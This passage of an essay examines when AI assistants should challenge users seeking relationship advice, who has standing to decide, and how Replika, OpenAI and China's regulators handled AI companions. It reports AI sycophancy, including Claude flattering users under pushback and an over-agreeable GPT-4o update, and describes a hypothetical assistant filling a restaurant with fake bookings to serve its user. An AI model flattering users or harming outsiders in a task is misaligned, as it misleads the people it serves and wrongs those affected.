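| | Warranted pushback (s) | Unwarranted pushback (u) | Net gain per 100 people |
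|---|---|---|---|
| Original Olmo assistant | 16% | 1% | 8.9 |
| Imitating human replies | about 54% | about 13% | 23.3 |
| Two-stage training | 51% | 6.4% | 26.1 |
| Challenging everyone | 100% | 100% | −10 |

Judgement can therefore be useful even when it is far from perfect, but the result depends on how many people need to be challenged. If only 5 in 100 do, the two-stage model gains 5.1 points and loses 6.1, so it does slightly more harm than good, and the original model, which pushes back less, does better. A company that doesn't know this proportion can't tell whether its model is accurate enough.

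The table also relies on the AI judge's view of who needed a challenge, which may be wrong. People with experience of giving advice were less convinced by the two-stage model than the AI judges were. In a blinded comparison, 159 of them ranked it above the original for longer-term help 56% of the time, and for what the person would want now 50% of the time. They also thought it slightly more likely to do harm, whereas the AI judges thought it less likely. All these judgments were guesses about strangers, and nobody followed up the people who had asked for advice.

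Models may have more information about when to challenge people than they use in their answers. A simple classifier applied to the original assistant's internal activity just before it answered picked out 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but only 5% of the assistant's replies in those situations challenged the person constructively. However, a classifier that used only a basic numerical summary of the post was nearly as good at distinguishing situations that called for comfort, challenge or practical help (60% against 65%). The information may therefore consist mostly of obvious cues, which would help little with a user whose messages look like everyone else's.

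How people judge advice also depends on what they are asked to consider. In *When AI Gives Advice*, the experts' preference for AI answers over Reddit's grew when they imagined someone following the advice for months. The experts worked in jobs such as teaching, human resources and personal training, and the posts came from a forum about self-discipline. A person who can't get up in the morning can describe most of the problem alone, which is seldom true of a person in a quarrel.

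### One side of a story about two people

The woman in the reassurance case can tell the assistant that her partner answered late and sounded flat, but not that his manager was standing beside him, because she doesn't know. A more capable model will draw better conclusions from her account, but it can't recover facts missing from it.

Some invented numbers show how little one side can establish. Suppose that 30% of the partners in such cases really are losing interest. A woman whose partner is losing interest describes a cold evening 90% of the time, and an anxious woman whose partner is only busy does so 60% of the time. After one such description, the probability that he is losing interest is

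$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}\approx 0.39$$

An assistant that treated ten such evenings as independent evidence would arrive at 96%. But all ten reports come from the same worried person, and any bias in one probably affects the rest, so the right figure may still be close to 39%. Remembering earlier conversations gives an assistant good evidence that she has a habit, but it can also make the assistant far more confident about him without giving it much new information about him.

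Training on human advice doesn't solve this, since Reddit users also read only one side. An assistant can at least mention that the partner has a point of view, which Cheng and colleagues found flattering replies do less often. It can also ask about him, but the 20 assistants averaged only 13% on Sturgeon and colleagues' test of asking for missing information.

Users also argue back. In a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Its overall rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations was 25%, a figure the software developer Willison (2026) quotes from the same study. Anthropic partly blames users' one-sided stories, and it trained Claude to stay neutral using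 artificial conversations with similar pressure.

That should reduce flattery, but the woman may also push back because the assistant has misunderstood her partner, in which case the assistant should change its mind. An automatic grader reading the transcript has no more information about his side than the assistant does.

### Trials of less agreeable assistants

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a trial of pushback. The three-week study randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. One version affirmed the user's views, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The topics should have favoured pushback, since they involved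 possibly unwise behaviour such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

Users of the affirming version were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family as a source of advice. Emotional well-being did not differ between the affirming version and either of the others. Ibrahim and colleagues planned their comparisons around the affirming version, so the trial gives a reason to remove flattery but little evidence that challenging people is better than staying neutral.

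In a further experiment with 1,099 people, users of an affirming chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral one did after a single conversation about a conflict. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from their critical chatbot rather than from flattery.

In a more encouraging trial, reported in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a single session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about their breakup reduced their distress seven days later, compared with people who only filled in questionnaires. A smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. Since the comparison group had no conversation at all, any conversation might have helped, even one that didn't challenge people's beliefs. These users had also come for help with a breakup, and some still found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable.

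People can also find advice convincing without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a person, or getting no advice. They found the AI advisers more convincing than the human ones, but donations were about the same in all three groups. Most of Luettgau's participants, however, said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, so perhaps people follow advice about their own problems more readily than advice about giving money away.

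### Reminders and time away

Milder interventions include reminders to take a break, reminders that a companion is an AI, and suggestions to contact a friend. There seems to be no good randomised trial of any of them, although some US states now require companion apps to remind users that they aren't talking to a person.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo think reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could backfire. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Telling an isolated person that her only support isn't human may make her feel more alone. Their paper is an opinion piece,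 so their case against reminders is untested, as is the case for them.

There is better evidence for giving up AI altogether. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a two-week randomised experiment with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. Giving it up made people less lonely and led them to socialise more. They had mostly not been using it for company, since only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Perhaps someone who can't ask ChatGPT about a spreadsheet asks a colleague instead, and the two end up spending more time together.

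Giving people a companion chatbot has had less effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. The trial was small enough to miss a modest effect, and its participants hadn't sought out a companion. Even if using AI less is good for people, a reminder helps only if it gets them to use it less, and anyone can dismiss a reminder in a second.

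### Acceptance and reactance

Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, studied how 305 people responded to AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. The scenarios varied in how much initiative the assistant took, so "soft" may mean only that the steering was mild, not that it was limited to choices that weren't truly voluntary.

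Based on these results, the woman would probably tolerate a suggestion to ring a friend, though it might not help her, and she would probably object if the assistant messaged her partner. Participants sometimes resisted an AI acting on its own even when they didn't think it reduced their autonomy, so asking users whether a feature respects their autonomy doesn't reliably predict whether they will tolerate it.

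A good suggestion can also fail because the person resists it. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the concept of reactance, the tendency to resist when we feel that someone is threatening our freedom. Lee explains that people may then reject the message, argue with it or stop listening. The woman who hears that she has asked nine nights in a row may defend the habit more firmly, or switch to an app that doesn't track how often she asks.

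A company can easily overestimate its success if users leave. Suppose a coach makes 60 of 100 users better off by 1 point each and drives the other 40 to a more flattering app, where each loses 2 points. A survey of the remaining users will show an average gain of 1 point, but the average for all 100 is a loss of 0.2 points.

Lee recommends borrowing from motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor responds to resistance by offering another way of seeing the problem, rather than confronting it, and leaves the conclusion to the client. The assistant might ask the woman what she hopes to feel after tonight's answer. This is kinder than a lecture and may well work better. But reactance also protects people by alerting them to pressure they may have good reason to refuse. A designer who wants to avoid reactance completely will be tempted to steer users so gently that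 they don't notice.

### A trial that would settle most of this

Researchers could recruit people who already take relationship worries to an assistant several times a week. After the participants had agreed that they might get challenges they hadn't asked for, the researchers would randomly give each of them one of four assistants:

- the ordinary assistant;
- an honest assistant that avoids flattery and challenges people only on request;
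- the honest assistant with unrequested challenges whenever it judges that they would help;
- the honest assistant with equally frequent unrequested challenges, on evenings picked by lot.

Comparing well-timed challenges with none would show whether pushback helps, and comparing them with random challenges would show whether the model's judgement adds anything. Both the well-timed and the random challenges would have to stop if a user mentioned threats or violence.

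The trial should last a year, and then everyone should use the ordinary assistant for three months to see whether any benefit lasts. The researchers would measure loneliness, time spent with other people, and how easily participants can leave a worry alone for an evening. In the first week, participants would write down what they want from their relationships. At the end, they would learn which assistant they had and then judge the year against those notes. Willing partners would also answer questions, to show how often the assistant had been wrong about them. The analysis would have to include everyone who quit or switched to another app.

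The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery changed social satisfaction by about 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would require about 390 people per group. The benefit of good timing might be half as large, which would require nearly 1,600 per group. Allowing for dropouts, the proposed trial needs about 8,000 participants, a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If challenges timed by the model did no better than randomly timed ones, the company could not claim that its model can identify when a user needs to be challenged.

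## Who should make the judgement: the designer, the system, the people concerned or the public

Even if a trial showed that a model could tell when a worried person needs a challenge, and that its challenges helped, that alone would not entitle its maker to use it to challenge people who hadn't agreed to it. A marriage counsellor in a restaurant may see what is wrong between the couple at the next table, but that doesn't give her the right to start treating them.

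### Being right and having standing

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should be in charge because they know best. He was arguing with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more political power than other citizens. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that this question can have a good answer, but "because I know best" isn't one. He thinks expertise justifies authority only if people in general, leaving out the crazy ones, could accept that the expert has it.

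In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He may be right, but his point weakens the majority's claim to make the judgement and does little to support the expert's.

Estlund's argument seems even stronger for love than for economics, because one person may regard a priest as the expert, another a couples therapist and another a relative. *Authority and Expertise*, a philosophical paper, adds that an expert's orders can justify her authority only if they are easier to identify and follow than the reasons behind them. A pilot's order to fasten seat belts meets this condition, but an order to "stop needing so much reassurance" does not, because most of the difficulty is in working out what it requires.

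Estlund is writing about laws, which the state enforces. His argument doesn't apply to a chatbot's advice, which forces nobody to do anything, just as Mill's bystander needs no authority to say what he thinks. But a company needs some standing to steer people without their knowledge, or to impose rules they can't switch off.

Abiri (2026) goes further in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that AI systems already govern people because they influence what people see and which options they have. He distinguishes alignment, or whether a system pursues the right goals, from legitimacy, or whether the people subject to it accept its power as rightful. Social media companies gave far more people a chance to be heard, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri's legitimacy depends on what people believe, and they can believe in an authority that has no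 right to its power. This differs somewhat from what Estlund means by legitimacy, but neither kind follows from good results.

Standing also depends on roles. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) notes that a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round. A general-purpose assistant has no settled role of this kind. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) describes a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts telling it about personal troubles. The tutor has standing to correct the code, but it isn't obvious that it has standing to try to improve the young person's friendships.

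### The designer

The designer's best argument for making the judgement is that it can't avoid doing so, since every default affects what bonds people form. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI when she wrote her 2025 essay on Reservoir Samples, explains that developers strongly influence how "alive" a model seems through the examples, tone and boundaries they choose in training. OpenAI could train a model to seem conscious but chose not to. It wants ChatGPT to be warm without trying to form an emotional bond, and it won't give the assistant a made-up life story, romantic interests or a fear of death, because it expects these to invite unhealthy dependence. But ChatGPT may answer "I'm doing well" when someone asks how it is, since constant reminders that it has no feelings get tiresome.

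The designer can also test a model before release, and a court can make the designer pay for harm the model causes. Iason Gabriel, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Manzini's co-authors, said in an interview that developers have a responsibility to think ahead because they know things about the technology before others do (Hendrix, 2024, *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*).

Manzini and colleagues argue that a relationship between a user and an assistant always involves the developer too. If people come to depend on a product for something as basic as companionship, the developer owes them a duty of care. At the least, it should limit the harm to them if it withdraws the product. But this duty doesn't entitle the developer to steer them, just as a surgeon's duty of care doesn't entitle her to operate without the patient's consent.

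The designer's main weakness as a judge is that it profits from use. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns that companies have a financial motive to maximise engagement, especially as they introduce advertising into assistants. A company that fears lawsuits may have the opposite bias and make its assistant colder than most users need.

Nobody chose the designer to make this judgement either, as some people who replied to Jang's essay told her. One asked her to trust users as adults who know what they are taking part in. Another wrote, "You have no right to mess with my relationships, real or imagined". This complaint is weak against a company that declines to build a character who fears death, because nobody is owed such a product, but it is stronger when a company changes a companion that someone has talked to every day for a year. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), people with AI companions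 found the platform's interventions more disruptive than anything from their social circles or public opinion, and they had no comparable power over the company.

Better procedures don't fully solve the problem of companies making these judgements. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Such a board can make the company's use of its power less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify the company having that power. The same is true of the rules AI companies publish for their models.

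### The system

A written rule about relationship questions has to cover both the woman in the reassurance case, who is asking for the ninth evening in a row, and a man whose girlfriend has stopped replying after threatening to kill herself. No rulebook can list all such differences in advance. The assistant sees the actual messages, so it can respond to details the designer never thought of.

An AI system's values come from training, so even when it has wide discretion, its judgement is mostly the designer's, exercised indirectly. Someone who thinks OpenAI has no right to decide what a good relationship is would therefore have much the same objection to ChatGPT deciding it.

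Sometimes the designer doesn't make the judgement either, because training also has unintended effects. If an assistant picked up a slight tendency to tell people to leave their partners, neither OpenAI nor anyone else would have judged this to be good for people, and nobody would be ready to defend it.

An assistant also has nothing to lose by judging badly because, as Manzini and colleagues point out, a user's anger, disappointment or loss of trust can't hurt it. A friend who gives bad advice about a marriage has to face the couple afterwards. The system can therefore reasonably decide how to apply somebody's wishes in a particular situation, but it needs to get those wishes from someone with a better claim to make the judgement.

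### The user

The user has an obvious claim to make the judgement, because it is her life. Amelia Miller, a "human-AI relationship coach", gives users a practical way to act on that claim. Her coaching grew out of research in early 2025, when she interviewed a woman who had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for more than 18 months. The woman sometimes got frustrated with it, but told Miller that she couldn't "delete him" because it was too late.

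Miller tells people to decide what they want AI for and write it down as a "personal AI constitution", according to a column by Parmy Olson in The Korea Herald. They can then add it to the chatbot's custom instructions, which change its later answers. Berkman Klein Center's *AAI researcher's second job* (2026) lists two other parts of her coaching: learning how chatbots create a feeling of intimacy, and an "analog gym" for practising conversations with people. One client spent a long commute talking to ChatGPT. Miller suggested a list of people he could ring instead, but he doubted that anyone would want to hear from him. She asked how he would feel if they rang him, and he admitted that he would feel good.

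On a calm Sunday, the woman in the reassurance case could write, "If I ask what his silence means, tell me once that you can't know, then ask whether I've talked to him." An assistant that followed this instruction on Tuesday night would have a good answer to Estlund's question, because she gave it the authority to respond this way until she changes her mind.

It is unclear how well the method works. The Hustle's *A coach for your AI relationship woes* reports that Miller had just over a dozen clients, mostly men in tech, who are probably better than most people at rewriting a chatbot's settings. A woman who can't imagine deleting her companion may not want to write rules that make it less charming.

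How well users' own rules work also depends on the designer, who decides how closely the model follows custom instructions and which ones it ignores. An update can undo months of adjustment. The people in *Large Language Lovers* used various tricks to steer their companions, sometimes to try to restore one that the platform had changed.

In the interview with Hendrix, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and another of Manzini's co-authors, imagines an assistant with a dial for friction. She says people would turn it up enough to make things interesting but never enough to hurt, although people often learn from painful friction. This is a good reason not to mistake an adjustable assistant for human company, but a weak reason to take the dial away from users, since we would then have to ask what right someone else had to set it.

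Manzini and colleagues hold that a user's choice counts as consent only if she is capable of making it, nobody else controls it, and she knows the relevant facts. Because a relationship with an assistant can change over time, they want developers to find ways to renew consent without wearing people out with questions, but they leave the methods to later research.

### The partner, family and friends

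The people around the user bear some of the consequences but are nearly always missing from the conversation. For *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about people using AI in their romantic relationships. They call one common arrangement a "covert triad", a relationship that appears to involve two people but includes a third party that only one of them knows about. AI becomes a third party when it interprets the partner and proposes what to say to him and why, but not when it only corrects spelling.

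In one of Wang and Luppi's cases, a wife found out that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. In another, a man felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" whenever he argued with his girlfriend. In a third, a woman uploaded the whole chat history of her relationship for assessment, and the model rated her boyfriend the better communicator, so the result doesn't always favor the user over the absent partner. Wang and Luppi searched with phrases like "boyfriend using AI to text me", which will mostly find problems, and they don't claim to know how common any of this is.

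The partner's best argument is that he knows half of the story. If the woman in the reassurance case pastes in his messages, she is sharing words he wrote only for her. An interviewee in a study that Wang and Luppi cite was reluctant to do this because "it's also their texts". People have always discussed their partners with friends, but a man can ask his girlfriend's best friend what the friend has been telling her, and he can't ask an assistant he has never heard of.

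The husband is a weak choice of judge because he has his own interests, which may include keeping his wife from talking. Few people think a husband should have to approve what his wife's friends tell her, and a violent husband would use that power at once. He does have standing to object when an assistant presents guesses about him as facts or writes to him in her name, but not to decide what she may ask about her own life.

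An innocent request can hurt outsiders. In Vallor's example, someone asks an assistant to book a quiet restaurant for an anniversary, and it books a table and then fills the rest of the room with 50 fake reservations. An assistant that helps a user win every quarrel at home would hurt the user's partner in a similar way. Gabriel concludes more generally that aligning an assistant with its user isn't enough, because other people have claims too.

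Family members can have stronger claims than a partner's wish for privacy. Manzini and colleagues say that a relationship with an assistant may be inappropriate, even if it benefits the user, when it leads him to neglect loved ones who materially depend on him. A father who spends every evening with a companion app wrongs his child. But the duty to spend time with the child is the father's, and it doesn't follow that the company may trick him into fulfilling it.

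### The public

Only the public can bind every company at once, through its laws, and it can do so on behalf of the people affected. Abiri suggests that institutions people already regard as authoritative should make the rules about AI, that companies should explain the rules in a way ordinary people understand, and that anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review. Under such rules, someone whose AI companion had changed overnight might get a short letter with the reasons and have somewhere to appeal.

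However, laws have to be written for people in general, and a rule based on the average may suit nobody. If people chose how much an assistant should challenge them on a scale from 0 to 10, and half wanted 1 and half wanted 9, a rule set at the average would give everyone a 5. Caplan's objection also applies here, since a majority has no special insight into someone else's love life. Majorities have outlawed interracial marriage and same-sex relationships.

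Companies can also ask the public directly. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

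The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, as seems likely, random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

Above all, OpenAI made the final decisions itself. Its staff turned disagreements into proposals, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The staff didn't check the final wording with the participants. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules with higher authority. Its later rule about users' real-world ties is at the top level, so public input would be least likely to change it. OpenAI openly lists many of these limits, including doubt about whether a largely automated process provides enough legitimacy. Participants also judged answers in isolation,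 so they could approve of erotica without having to think about emotional reliance.

Even so, asking 1,000 people is better than asking none, and it can reveal a blind spot shared by a company's staff. In Vallor's terms, the people consulted have a voice but no say in the decision.

### The five claimants compared

| | Knowledge of the case | Accountability | Conflict of interest | Undoing a mistake |
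|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Much about users in general, little about one couple | Courts, regulators and customers can reach it | High: it earns money from use and fears lawsuits | One update corrects it for everybody, but can hurt people attached to the old version |
| System | The conversation, usually from one side | None of its own | Whatever bias its training gave it | The next answer can be different, if anyone tells it about the mistake |
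| User | The most about her own life, less about her partner's and perhaps her own habits | She bears most of the results | Comfort tonight against what she wants in the long run | Quick for a setting, slow for a habit |
| Partner, family and friends | Their own side, which the others lack | The user can argue with them or leave | Sometimes severe, as with a controlling partner | Hard, because they seldom know what the assistant told her |
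| Public | Averages | Elections and courts | Low in any one case, though majorities may dislike unusual lives | Slow, because laws take years to change |

No claimant does well on all four tests, and adding up the scores wouldn't settle who should decide, because the tests measure how far one could trust a claimant with that power, not whether the claimant has a right to it. A wise stranger who had no stake in the outcome and had to answer for every mistake would pass all four, but would still have no right to rearrange somebody's marriage. The user does rather badly on conflict of interest and on knowledge of her own habits. Her claim rests instead on Feinberg's point, which isn't in the table, that a person has a right to govern her own life, even if she does it badly.

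### Dividing the judgement

Since each party is good at something different, the obvious solution is to divide the work among them. The public would outlaw the worst abuses and make companies explain themselves. The designer would set outer limits, the user would choose within them, and the system would interpret that choice in each situation.

Manzini and colleagues call a relationship with an assistant appropriate if it meets a few minimum requirements based on four values: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. Beyond that, people are free to want any kind of relationship, or none. Some of the same researchers write in *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) that users should keep meaningful control over how deep and intense the relationship gets. Shared decision-making in medicine is a model for the middle ground. The doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient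 contributes her aims.

Letting people choose within limits set by the company works well for those who want something ordinary, but it doesn't help those who want something the limits rule out. A widower who prefers an AI companion to his old friends may choose ChatGPT's tone of voice, but he can't choose the companionship he came for. A company could also set its limits so narrowly that the choice means little, for instance by offering four personalities that all nag the user. And Manzini and colleagues note that people often just accept the default, in which case the designer has made the decision for them.

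How much standing a designer needs to set a limit depends on the reason it gives. It needs little to refuse to take part in deception or in harm to others, just as a tattooist needs little to refuse to tattoo faces. Imposing its own view of how much human company an adult should want requires much more.

### When two people want different things

The arrangement is designed for one user, but a relationship involves two people. Suppose the woman's partner finds out about the nine evenings and wants her to stop pasting his messages into the assistant. She wants to continue because their exact wording worries her. Any sensible outer limit would allow either wish, but no setting can satisfy both.

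If each user controls her own assistant, the woman can share her partner's messages with it, though only because she is the one who opened the app. If both partners must agree, he can refuse, but so can any controlling husband whose wife is trying to find out whether his behaviour is normal. The assistant could let her describe the messages but not paste them in. That may be a fair compromise, but the designer would then be settling a dispute between two people, one of whom has never used its product.

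Giving him an assistant of his own can make things worse. Wang and Luppi cite a study of couples in which each partner consults a separate model, until one of them announces, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend". Suppose each partner can choose an assistant that is even-handed or one that takes their side, and score the results with invented numbers, hers first:

| | His is even-handed | His takes his side |
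|---|---|---|
| **Hers is even-handed** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Hers takes her side** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever he picks, she scores one point more with an ally, and the same goes for him. So both pick allies and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The designer can help by setting an outer limit that stops its assistants from taking sides without evidence. This gives the couple what they would have chosen together, and the designer needs no theory of what is good for either of them. But one of them can still install a more flattering app from another company. Only a law could prevent that, and it is hard to see how a legislature would define a fair account of a domestic quarrel.

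Couples who use one assistant together can avoid some of this. Wang and Luppi describe a woman who kept having the same argument with her boyfriend about chores. The couple switched on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to translate what each was saying to the other. She thought it helped because neither of them "had to be the bad guy". Both could accept its role because both had asked for its help. This isn't possible when the other person doesn't want to take part, or when the user needs to talk about that person in private.

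In those cases, the absent partner needs protection that doesn't depend on his consent. The assistant can answer the woman's questions about her own life whether or not he approves. It can suggest that she leave out things he told her in confidence when they don't affect the answer. If she asks for a message to him, it can draft one for her to send and suggest she tell him that it wrote the draft. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment in which such a disclosure only partly restored the recipient's sense that the message was genuine, so he may still mind, but he can then raise it with her.

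## What happened when companies and governments decided for users

Companies and governments have so far made most decisions about how AI companions treat people, and users have often heard about them afterwards. Replika removed sexual role-play in 2023, OpenAI took away a ChatGPT model that some users loved, and China and California adopted rules on companion chatbots. Researchers have measured how users reacted to the two companies' decisions. The rules are newer, so their requirements are easier to describe than their effects.

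### Replika drops sexual role-play

On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexually inappropriate content through the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

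*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company gave no warning and that users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, on 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February switch back to their original companion.

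De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the update:

| | Before (3,072 posts) | After (9,721 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the rise. It is less clear how much harm the removal did, because people post more when they are angry, and mentioning depression is not a diagnosis. The software that sorted the posts also made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had classed as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion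 altogether.

De Freitas later repeated the analysis for a Nature Human Behaviour paper that also covers ChatGPT. In that paper, the share of negative posts on the Replika forum rose from 13% to 38%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). The daily counts in the table imply a rise from about 25% to 38%. The two analyses differ on the share before the update, probably because they classified posts by different methods, so the increase could be about 13 points or 25. Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) reports that negative posts stayed above their earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days.

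Surveys help explain why people took it so hard. In one, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another, 120 users rated how much they would mourn permanently losing various things, from 0 to 100. Their Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. These were enthusiasts from Replika's own communities, so the typical user is probably less attached.

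Some users felt that the companion itself had rejected them. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* quotes a 62-year-old man who compared the experience to a woman he loved telling him "let's just be friends". But many participants in that small study blamed the developers, and saw their companion as a fellow victim with no control over what it said.

Other users had wanted less sex from the app. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) collects complaints from people who had installed Replika to talk about their problems and got unwanted sexual messages. Some accused the company of using sex to sell subscriptions. The removal might have relieved these users, and they had little reason to post about it. A setting for sexual content could have served both groups of adults, but it would not have solved the problem with minors unless the age checks worked.

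Even after the company removed the feature, Italy's regulator fined it €5 million in 2025, and Harvard Gazette reports that Italy still bans the app.

### ChatGPT loses its warmth, gets it back and loses it again

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it. The company called the model "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledged that many users had found this distressing, according to Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade*. It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, the flaw that critics of preference training complain about. People had used the flattering version for only a few days, so few can have become attached to it.

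In early August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. People had used GPT-4o for a long time, and GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI gave paying users the old model back.

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of the protest posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). In 402 of them, or 27%, the writer expressed some kind of bond with the model. Many others complained that they had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building routines around its answers, and that these routines no longer worked. Writers in both groups resented having no choice, and one compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away".

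A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found complaints about notice periods, the pace of retirement and the limits of a company's power to change a model. About 11% of the posts that could be sorted by theme concerned the campaign itself. A company that attributes such a protest to users' emotional attachment to a model will therefore misread much of it.

Negative posts on the ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33% in the month after the change. Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak* reports that anger was the dominant emotion there, while Replika users showed more sadness.

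In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which is slower because it works through a problem before answering, regardless of which model the user had picked. Someone who had just regained access to GPT-4o could then find a different model answering when she was most upset. OpenAI said a reasoning model would give people in acute distress better answers.

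On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Since then, the company said, it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Developers could still use it through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to outside software, and business and education customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

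The 0.1% figure is a good reason to stop spending engineers' time on an old model, but a poor measure of how much users lost when it was retired. If 500 million people used ChatGPT, 0.1% would be half a million people a day. They still wanted the model after OpenAI had spent six months steering everybody towards its replacements, so they probably cared about it more than the average user ever had.

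This protest did influence OpenAI, which says users' feedback shaped its next two models. But the company found out what users wanted mainly by taking something away and seeing who objected.

### China limits emotional dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, published the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities had identified risks including emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

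The Measures cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and sustain an emotional exchange with the user, according to Just Security. They exempt ordinary tools for customer service, work, education and research. Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users full control over their personal data, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services*. Other provisions address emotional dependence and harm to users' real relationships.

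The Cyberspace Administration released a draft for public comment on 27 December 2025. AI Spectrum India's *China releases draft rules for AI-powered human-like interaction services* gives 25 January as the deadline for comments by email or post. The final rules seem narrower than the draft. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that they newly exclude customer service bots and productivity tools, though its report also omits the Cyberspace Administration from the list of issuing bodies. If the report is right about the scope, the change would have helped businesses more than people with AI companions.

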